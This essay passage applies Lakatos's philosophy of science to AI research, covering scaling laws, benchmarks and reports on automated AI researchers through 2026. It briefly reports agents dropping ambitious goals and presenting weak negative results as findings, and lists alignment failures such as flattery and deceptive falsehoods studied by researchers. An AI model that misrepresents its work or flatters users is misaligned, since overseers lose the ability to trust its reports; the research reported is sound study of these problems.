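Recent results are mixed. In 2025 Nvidia released Nemotron-H, a family of models in which Mamba layers replace most of the transformer's attention layers, and reported that they matched transformers of similar size while running up to three times as fast. The Chinese company MiniMax had built large models mostly from a related kind of layer that also needs less computation, but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers found the software for these layers much less mature. They also said that mixed designs had looked just as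 good on the standard benchmarks, but that larger versions were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning, a weakness those benchmarks had missed.

In 2026, "Mamba-3" reported that a version of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored 1.8 percentage points higher on average than the next best design of its kind. It was still worse than a transformer at retrieving exact details from a text, and the paper predicted that future models would combine the two designs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released the same year, already does something similar, with a fixed-size memory in three quarters of its attention layers. An engineering rival can therefore survive as a component of the incumbent, whereas Lavoisier's chemistry could not have become part of phlogiston theory.

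### When the curves cross

Suppose an incumbent scores 70 on some open-ended scale and gains 2 points a year, while a rival scores 40 and gains 8. The 30-point gap shrinks by 6 points a year, so the rival catches up after five years. After one year, the scores are 72 and 48. If a laboratory then drops every method that is more than 20 points behind, it drops the rival that would later have overtaken the incumbent. Had it applied the same rule eight months later, it would have kept the rival.

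Extra labour changes the outcome according to where it goes. If progress is proportional to labour, and the incumbent gets i times its present labour and the rival r times, they meet after

30 / (8r − 2i) years.

The rival catches up only if r is more than a quarter of i.

| Labour on the incumbent | Labour on the rival | Scores after one year | They meet after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | Same as now | 72 and 48 | 5 years |
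| Ten times | Ten times | 90 and 120 | 6 months |
| Ten times | Five times | 90 and 80 | 18 months |
| Ten times | Same as now | 90 and 48 | No crossing until the incumbent saturates |

In the last case, suppose the incumbent can never score above 90. It reaches that limit in one year, and the rival reaches it after six and a quarter. The extra labour delays the change by only fifteen months, but somebody must keep funding the rival even though it trails by 42 points after the first year.

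Even when both methods get ten times the labour, the rival is more than 20 points behind for the first two months, and a review in that time would lead the laboratory to drop it. A faster laboratory might well hold its reviews that early, because after a tenth of a year both methods have had as much work as they previously had in a year. The scores at that point are again 72 and 48, so the laboratory would drop the rival after five weeks, although the rival would have beaten the incumbent within six months of the start.

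### Leniency and its costs

Lakatos said in his 1973 radio talk that "one must treat budding programmes leniently". In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *LakatosImre Quotations*, he also called it wrong to wait until a programme has exhausted its power before introducing a rival. He was lenient even about contradictions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Under the accepted laws, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate energy and spiral inwards. Bohr used those laws to calculate the orbits but declared that in certain orbits the electron does not radiate. Lakatos thought Bohr was right to set the inconsistency aside and carry on, and the model did account for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

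Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected that leniency made the theory empty. He argued that if scientists must abandon programmes that do badly, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may carry on regardless, the rule is hardly different from "anything goes". Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, and asked only that they admit how badly a programme was doing. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no developed reply to Feyerabend's full dilemma.

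DARPA's early grants show that leniency can protect an established approach. Symbolic AI received generous support for decades with little evaluation, and its leaders kept promising more than they delivered. The agency was lenient mainly to people it already knew, while neural networks and hidden Markov models, which later proved more successful, got much less attention.

Leniency also requires a lot of support when most young ideas are bad. If one rival in fifty would eventually win, and each needs five years of support to show it, a success takes 250 project-years on average. In Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris's (2025) economic model, deep learning can make an idea worth pursuing by raising the expected value of the knowledge or by lowering the cost of the attempt. Automated researchers could also lower that cost, though experiments that need a lot of computing power would remain expensive.

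A laboratory could score the rate of improvement instead of the current level. In the worked example, that would favour the rival from the start. But young methods often improve quickly because the easy improvements come first. Suppose another rival also starts at 40 and gains 8 points in its first year, but each year's gain is a fifth smaller than the last. It gets within about 12 points of the incumbent in the seventh year and then falls further behind. After one year, the two rivals would have the same score. A second or third year of results would help distinguish them, as would a comparison at several model sizes, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing power.

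Dehghani and colleagues propose limiting how much tuning each method gets, so that a large budget cannot raise its score. They also want reviewers to use benchmarks as a sanity check on a new approach, without requiring it to beat the leading method immediately. *Position* (2026), a paper on the place of ideas in machine learning research, goes further and recommends judging an idea by experiments tailored to it, which would have let Lavoisier argue for his theory by weighing substances.

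Tailored experiments can also make a bad idea look good. Dehghani and colleagues describe this problem in research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. The field has no standard test, so researchers often find a setup that suits their own model, and the ranking of the same methods can change with the measure used. A laboratory could reduce this risk by having each rival's developers name their test before they run it, and by scheduling the review based on how much work has been done rather than how much time has passed.

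## Progressive and degenerating programmes when labour is abundant

Lakatos distinguished promising research programmes from failing ones by whether they predict new facts and whether some of those predictions prove true. He devised this test for a science in which a good scientist might need months to work out a prediction and years to test it. If automated researchers make both steps quick and easy, even a failing programme can produce many new theories and confirmed predictions.

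### Cheap repairs

Lakatos conceded in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that scientists with "sufficient resourcefulness and some luck" can get round his test and defend a false theory progressively for a long time. Abundant labour provides both, because more people can make more attempts to defend the theory.

He distinguished three kinds of ad hoc repair to the protective belt:

- Some repairs predict nothing new, as when scientists redefine a term so that an awkward case no longer counts.
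- Some make new predictions, but no test confirms them. Lakatos put the contraction proposed by Lorentz and FitzGerald in this group.
- Some make successful predictions but have no connection with the programme's plan for improving its theories.

Abundant labour makes it easier to find disconnected patches to a theory that succeed, because automated researchers can test a thousand patches and keep those that pass. Lakatos would still have called the programme degenerating, because the patches, unlike Newton's successive models, follow no common plan.

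Some of these patches are still worth keeping, because a patch that works can be a clue to a new hard core if somebody asks why it works. Lakatos's example is the formula that Max Planck proposed in October 1900 for the radiation from a hot body. Planck fitted it to measurements and disliked it for being arbitrary. Within two months he derived it by assuming that energy comes in discrete portions, which was the beginning of quantum theory.

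Researchers can also spend their time on problems that their own programme created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Lakatos judged Rudolf Carnap's attempt to work out how far evidence confirms a scientific theory. Each step raised sub-problems, their solutions raised more, and Carnap ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He and his followers solved many of these problems, so they thought the programme was doing well. Automated researchers could extend such a chain indefinitely. An operator could check for this by counting how many of the solved problems were ones that people outside the programme had wanted solved.

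### Successes by chance

Lakatos required only that some of a programme's new predictions prove true, so almost any programme with enough workers could meet his second condition by luck. When researchers test at the 5 per cent level, a false prediction passes one time in twenty, even if nobody cheats. If a programme makes 14 predictions, all of them false, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. If it makes 1,000, about 50 will pass, and if automated researchers make 100,000, about 5,000 will pass.

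Counting successes against attempts removes much of the problem. If all 100,000 predictions are false, the number of successes will usually lie between 4,860 and 5,140, so a much higher total is a sign that the programme has got something right. The table assumes that a test confirms a true prediction 80 per cent of the time:

| Share of predictions that are true | Apparent successes in 100,000 tests | Genuine successes among them |
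|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 5,300 | 320 |
| 10% | 12,500 | 8,000 |

A programme with 5,300 successes has clearly done better than chance, yet 94 per cent of those successes are flukes. Its researchers can find most of the flukes by testing the successes again on fresh data. About 256 true predictions and 249 false ones would pass a second test, and 205 true ones and 12 false ones would pass a third. The two extra rounds add fewer than 6,000 tests to the original 100,000. Abundant labour can therefore remove most of the flukes with little extra testing, provided that fresh data exist. If the researchers reuse the same records, or an instrument with the same fault, many of the flukes will pass again.

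The 5 per cent figure can also be too optimistic. Lakatos suspected that statistical techniques in the social sciences mainly produced "phoney corroborations", and he quoted the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had argued that better experiments usually make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics and easier in psychology. A physicist predicts a number, such as the 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit, and finer measurements leave less room for error. A psychologist often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups hardly ever have exactly the same average, so a large enough sample will show a difference, and a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time. With enough data, such a theory could succeed in nearly 50,000 of 100,000 predictions of this kind.

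### Registered predictions and surprise

Counting attempts requires a record of them. Lakatos wanted the scores of rival programmes "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". Human scientists find such a record hard to keep because they try many things informally and forget the failures. A company running automated researchers could have its software withhold the test data until an agent has registered a prediction, with a date and a probability.

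Dates matter because Lakatos credited the programme that predicted a fact, not one that accommodated it later. He says Descartes's followers explained everything that Newton's followers predicted, but only afterwards. An automated rival might explain a result within minutes of receiving it, and without a dated register nobody could tell that explanation from a prediction.

A programme could still fill its register with safe predictions. Lakatos originally counted a prediction as new only if neither a rival programme nor conventional wisdom led people to expect the result. One way to measure this is to divide the result's probability under the programme by its probability under the best rival. If those probabilities are 90 and 85 per cent, the ratio is 1.06 and the success barely favours the programme over its rival. The ratio rises to 90, which is strong support for the programme over its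 rival, if the rival's probability is only 1 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios from successive predictions gives a running score that starts at 1. A failed prediction lowers the score. If the programme gave a result a 90 per cent chance and the rival gave it 50, and the result does not occur, the score is multiplied by 10/50, or 0.2. This method limits how often luck alone produces a high score. If the rival's probabilities are correct, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however many predictions the programme makes. But a laboratory that starts 1,000 worthless programmes may still see up to about 50 of them reach 20, so it has to account for the number of programmes as well as the number of predictions.

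The rival's probabilities also have to change as results come in, or a programme could get credit repeatedly for the same prediction. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which applies Lakatos's test to neural networks as models of the brain, describes degenerating programmes as often confirming very similar ideas repeatedly. After a few confirmations, the rival's updated probability for the next one should be high, so the ratio falls towards 1.

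Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, persuaded him to count some known facts as novel if scientists had not devised the hard core to explain them. On this view, Mercury's orbit counts in favour of general relativity because Einstein had designed the theory to solve other problems. This criterion is hard to apply to a language model trained on most of the scientific literature, since any known fact may have influenced the theory it proposes. A developer could train a model only on work published before a certain date and see which later results it predicts.

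### Why not wait a little longer?

Even with an accurate score, a scientist doesn't know when to give up on a research programme. Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit. But if scientists may wait at all, he asked, "why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, he thought, the standards were only a "verbal ornament".

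Lakatos's defence was that he judged programmes and did not advise scientists. Yet in the same reply he said that journal editors should refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme, and that research foundations should refuse them money. If editors and foundations followed this advice, those scientists could mostly continue only in private. Editors and foundations would also need to know when to start refusing, which was Feyerabend's question, and Lakatos left that to their common sense.

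A thousandfold speed-up would cut ten years of work to less than four days, so a laboratory could be patient with programmes that no human funder would support. Lakatos's distinction between judging and advising would also be easier to maintain, because an automated researcher can persist with an unpromising programme without risking a career. But if the extra labour were spread across a thousand times as many programmes, each would get no more than before, and somebody would again have to decide which ones to stop.

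The search for whole-number atomic weights that Prout began in 1815 shows why the limit should not depend on labour alone. Lakatos mentions that Jean Stas, who had measured chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5, gave up in 1860, but the answer came from Rutherford's physics only after 1910. If the chemists alone had worked a thousand times faster, they would have done those 95 years of work in five weeks, long before the physics they needed existed. A funder who allowed a fixed amount of labour would have closed the programme within the year. Scheduling reviews by work done protects a young method whose progress depends on labour, but it would have harmed Prout's programme.

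Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category, stagnant, for programmes that scientists cannot test because of outside obstacles. He says that nobody can judge whether such a programme is promising or failing until the obstacle is gone. His main examples come from fundamental physics. If automated researchers speed up theory a thousandfold while experiments do not get faster, many more programmes will soon become stagnant.

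The fairest limit for a stagnant programme is probably the number of serious tests it has faced, regardless of the time or labour spent. But its members choose which predictions to make, so they could evade the limit by choosing ones that no existing instrument can check. Branahl reserves his category for scientists who are stuck despite their best efforts, so a funder would have to ask whether the programme's members had passed up a test they could have done.

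### Scaling up deep learning

Scaling up deep learning is a good case for Lakatos's test because the programme has had plenty of labour and has produced numerical predictions. Its hard core is the claim that neural networks keep improving in a regular way as developers increase their size, training data and training computation. This is narrower than Sutton's claim about search and learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls as a power of the training computation C. Roughly,

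L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues wrote the loss in terms of the number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and experiments fix the other constants.

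The two papers gave different rules for using extra computation. For ten times as much computation, the 2020 rule called for a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much training text, while the 2022 rule called for increasing both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, with about as much computation as DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-weight Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and did better on nearly every task. This result was a new fact in Lakatos's full sense, because the older rule had led people to favour the larger model. But it settled a dispute within the protective belt, and both sides accepted the hard core.

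OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes something close to a registered prediction. Soon after training began, OpenAI very accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It also predicted fairly well how often GPT-4 would solve most of a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to foresee. In one task, models had to judge whether a bet was wise when a sensible bet had lost or a foolish one had won. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

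A model's loss can fall smoothly while its ability jumps suddenly. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 0.6 per cent to 35 per cent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered this kind of explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), after other researchers had reported such jumps. They also used it to predict that a suitably harsh measure would produce jumps in image models where nobody had seen any, and they confirmed the prediction.

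Reinforcement learning on reasoning was a larger change. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed that accuracy in competition mathematics rose steadily each time it multiplied the computation used for reinforcement learning or for working on an answer. AlphaGo had also played better when it searched for longer, but nobody could have calculated o1's scores from the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022, which did not cover either kind of computation.

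Late in 2024, news reports described disappointing gains from larger pretraining runs, and many supporters of scaling pointed to reasoning as the new way to scale. This change looks like a repair made to save the programme, but it also led people to expect that more reinforcement learning would bring further gains. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o1's successor, o3, and got further gains.

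In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues made the expectation more exact. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a training run that took 100,000 hours of chip time. The curve closely predicted the second half. It levels off at a ceiling that they found depends on the training method, so more computation with the same method brings smaller and smaller gains.

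| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's loss (2020) | Predicted, with small deviations |
| GPT-3 learns tasks from a few examples in the prompt | Its developers expected improvement with size, but not from a scaling law |
| Chinchilla beats Gopher (2022) | Predicted, against the 2020 rule |
| Step-by-step reasoning improves answers (2022) | Found by experiment |
| GPT-4's loss (2023) | Predicted soon after training began |
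| Sudden jumps in ability | Explained afterwards, with a new prediction that succeeded |
| o1's gains from reinforcement learning (2024) | Not predicted by the laws of 2020 and 2022 |
| o3's further gains (2025) | Predicted in direction, but not in amount |

The programme is progressive by Lakatos's test, and the best evidence for this is its forecasts of loss. Its record of predicting abilities is weaker, because researchers found many of the most useful ones by trial and error.

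### Benchmark scores as new facts

Supporters of scaling cite benchmark scores more often than loss. The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported a top score of 3.0 per cent for AI models in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 per cent in *GPT-6 Astra*.

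The rise was remarkable, but a high score is not automatically a new fact in Lakatos's sense. No scaling law predicts scores on these puzzles, and supporters' expectation that scores would rise was too vague to earn much credit. Someone who had predicted in May 2025 that a model would pass 90 per cent by September 2026 would deserve a great deal of credit, because the designers meant the puzzles to resist larger models. The score would then have confirmed a surprising prediction about what a method can produce.

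Benchmark scores may also fail Zahar's condition, because developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train on similar puzzles. If a company has thousands of automated researchers working to raise one score, they are adjusting the protective belt to fit that score. A first attempt at a new kind of test is better evidence. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

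The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September the model had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for running the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A prediction about a benchmark should therefore specify the software as well as the model.

### The critics' case

The scaling programme's best-known critics can accept all these results. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), Yann LeCun still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text, and a teenager can learn to drive in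 about twenty hours. The programme's clearest successes are in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a computer can check the answers, so they provide little evidence about skills that can't be checked this way.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. Many of the best systems now write and run programs, and some check their proofs with formal software. Marcus can reasonably say that his rival programme called for such combinations first and supporters of scaling adopted them later. He can also object that "scaling" has meant larger models, then more data, then more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which makes it hard to say what would refute it. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that researchers committed to deep learning may blame a failure on too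 little computing power or data. They can always make this excuse, because they could always have used more of either.

The critics' own predictions have a mixed record. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering questions about this correctly. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* the same year, and the models have improved greatly since. But he also correctly predicted, before GPT-4 came out, that it would still make things up.

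LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence has no deadline, and neither does the opposite claim that scaling will eventually get there. The two sides could make part of the dispute testable by registering probabilities for a definite event, such as a robot controlled by a language model learning an unfamiliar household job from twenty hours of practice by the end of 2028. If supporters of scaling said 70 per cent and LeCun said 5 per cent, a success would multiply the ratio of their score to his by 14, and a failure would multiply it by 30/95, or about a third.

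## What automated research has found so far

By late 2026, automated researchers had solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts and found better ways to train AI models. Nearly all of their well-documented results are solved puzzles, in that people usually chose the question and a proof or an agreed score could show whether the answer was right. None of these results has replaced a framework, and it is hard to find one that counts as an anomaly.

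### Company figures and an outside check

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show the public how much of the company's research AI performs. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of that work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would mean spotting a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution, all without people.

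Anthropic measured its own work, drawing the index from internal records such as Slack messages and using its own models to make the ratings. The percentage also doesn't account for which tasks matter most, so an AI system could lead a quarter of the work without choosing a research direction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, announces an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports company data showing that agents now put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, they still did less work than people. They rarely did high-level planning. The Ukrainian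 news site Irtafax adds that on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data and access to staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation does not.

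Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, and METR warned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The best outside evidence therefore supports only a rough doubling in the speed of puzzle-solving, at a company that had some 30,000 agents running at any given time in August.

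### Mathematics and algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write, test and improve programs in the same kind of cycle that produced the bin-packing rule.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 arrangement of smaller blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works when the entries are complex numbers. This method also works on blocks, so it can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, and the saving compounds. For matrices about a million entries wide, a program would apply it ten times and use about 19 per cent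 fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method, since (48/49)¹⁰ is about 0.81.

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Each problem had a number to raise or lower, which the search needs in order to work.

Other systems have worked on problems that need a proof or a construction instead of a better score. Jeannot reports that in February 2026 Claude solved a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. Claude took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration. Its construction covered the odd-numbered cases, and Knuth wrote the proof that it works.

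The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture comes closer to an anomaly, because most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. But it left nothing unexplained. The OpenAI model built its counterexamples from accepted number theory, and anyone who knows that theory can see why they work. Mathematicians had to give up a belief about one problem but could keep all their methods and standards.

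In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors. The computer check rules out faulty steps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the theorem is worth having. Mathematicians may take years to read so much work closely, and they could find a useful new concept in it. Until they have read it, the manuscripts are mainly evidence of a great deal of puzzle-solving.

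### A learning rule nobody designed

In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* the work that Silver described in his interview. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how experience changes an agent. Researchers have usually written these rules by hand. Under a typical rule, the agent predicts how much reward it will collect from each situation, then moves that prediction towards the sum of the reward it just received and its prediction for the next situation.

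Oh and colleagues used a second network to learn the rule. Their agents produced predictions with fixed meanings and lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The second network took a record of what had happened to an agent and set targets for all these outputs, and the agent adjusted itself to match them. The researchers then adjusted the second network to increase the agents' reward. They ran this process on 57 Atari video games, where the resulting rule beat the leading human-designed ones. It also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it.

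The researchers found that some of the unlabelled numbers rose shortly before important events, such as a large reward. The system had learned to use quantities that nobody had defined, which is the nearest thing to a new concept in this record. It still falls short of a new framework, because people had supplied the reward, the games and the idea that an agent learns by moving its predictions towards targets, and the new rule fits within search and learning.

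### Fixing known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task with more room for invention. They chose ten ways language models misbehave, including flattering users, stating falsehoods under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and shared the result with the others.

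The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model scores 0.4 on a benchmark before training and 0.7 afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. For each failure, the researchers combined the scores on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops sharply when a method does poorly on any one of them. A method that closes 50, 50 and 8 per cent of the gaps gets 27 per cent instead of the ordinary average of 36.

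On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, so humans made an important contribution by choosing several different tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was unequal. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, random measurement errors would typically make the top one look better than it is by about 2.6 times the usual size of an error.

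Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests that people may not need to supply the direction. A wider range of ideas was not associated with higher scores either. The range stayed roughly level or shrank slightly while scores kept rising, as one would expect if the problems could be solved by improving known kinds of method.

The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result, and could not change the paper later. This creates a record of failures as well as successes, which Lakatos wanted and human scientists seldom keep. But the agents did not have to forecast the score, so nobody can search the record for results that differed from a forecast. A method that failed in a revealing way would rank low on the leaderboard like any other failure.

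### Two open-ended questions

Success is harder to define when a question is open-ended. One test is to submit AI-written papers for blind peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana sent three to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Peer review is noisy, however. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

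Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used a stricter method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the results.

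The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers criticized unprincipled experiments and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, so a lack of initial ideas was not the main problem. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and treated those results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, though they had days left and more than half of their model budget. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

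A laboratory that relied on such agents could easily drop a promising young framework after one quick trial, however many copies it ran.

The study covers only two papers, and its reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the cause was probably not a quirk of one model or its software. Newer models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

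| Result | How people judged it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Number of multiplications | Puzzle solved |
| Claude on Knuth's problem | Proof | Puzzle solved |
| Disproof of Erdős's conjecture | Proof | Puzzle solved, with an unexpected answer |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Formal proof for many of them | Puzzles solved, where the proofs hold |
| The learned update rule | Reward in games | Puzzle solved, using undefined quantities |
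| Methods for ten alignment failures | Benchmarks, some of them hidden | Puzzles solved |
| Two open-ended AI papers | Review by the original researchers | Puzzles not solved |

Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that the scientist's role can now shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the AI system and supervising it. This fairly describes several of these projects, but setting the objective is still a large role, because an objective usually assumes what counts as a good answer, and a new framework may change what counts.

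### A model that stops at 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test in which a model trained only on texts written up to 1911 would try to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A cutoff early in 1905 would allow the same test for special relativity. Wolf has similarly called for a benchmark that tests whether a model can challenge its own training data.

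A model with the 1905 cutoff could read Lorentz and Poincaré, so its main task would be to drop the ether, and graders might disagree about whether a vague answer had done so. The 1911 version would be easier to grade, because the literature of the time already recorded an unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. A model that derived this number from a theory of gravity with no adjustable parameters would clearly have succeeded.

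Researchers have begun to build models with early training cutoffs, mostly for other purposes. A group at the University of Zurich made Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion weights, to study how people thought in the past. The earliest version's training data stops at 1913, two years before general relativity. Each model learned from about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned from about 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. Nobody has yet convincingly reported a model with an early cutoff deriving either theory, and three problems would make any result hard to interpret.

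Leaked data is the most obvious problem. A library may catalogue a whole journal under the year of its first issue, or a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. If one token in a million comes from after the cutoff, 80 billion tokens include 80,000 from after it, enough for a short book on relativity. Later training can also leak modern knowledge. If developers use a modern language model to teach the model trained on old text to answer questions, or to grade its physics, they may reward it for giving answers that resemble Einstein's.

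The opposite problem is that a model trained on the small amount of old text available may be unable to do ordinary physics. In that case, its failure to discover relativity would not be evidence about frameworks. Researchers could check by giving it puzzles that physicists solved soon after the cutoff by familiar methods. If it solved those and still kept the ether in its theories, the failure would be much more informative.

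Finally, the prompt may give away the answer. Asking what would follow if light had the same speed for every observer gives the model one of Einstein's two postulates. Even a neutral summary of the Michelson–Morley experiment helps, because it picks out one result from thousands that a physicist of the time might have worried about. Jedlička mentions an older example, BACON, a program that looked for simple numerical laws relating two variables. It could recover Kepler's law linking a planet's distance to the length of its year, but only after people had given it those two columns of numbers. Selecting among answers afterwards can be just as misleading. If a researcher collects ten thousand answers and publishes the one that resembles relativity, it was the researcher who recognised the right answer.

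### How many leaps AI research needs

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI research could change enormously even if AI systems never pass such a test. In May 2026 he estimated about a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He is very confident that AI will automate large parts of engineering. He sees the least evidence that AI can produce paradigm-shifting insights, which he says are relatively few. But he argues that better engineering alone would produce companies that move faster and need less labour.

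The engineering half of his argument has good support. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on a benchmark for reproducing published papers' results from their code and data, and fifteen months later they had saturated it. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same strength in their agents.

Critics doubt that engineering takes up enough of the work. One estimate is that the best researchers spend 20 per cent of their time on carrying out experiments and 80 per cent on deciding which to do. If AI makes a share a of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, research goes

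1/(1 − a)

times as fast. With a at 20 per cent, the most that automation can achieve is a speed-up of 1.25 times. METR's findings suggest that this is too pessimistic for Anthropic. Even if AI explains only a little over half of the extra progress there, the speed-up from AI is about 1.5 times, which requires a to be at least a third. The formula assumes that people go on dividing their time as before, though. In practice, researchers who can run experiments cheaply may run more of them and think less about each one.

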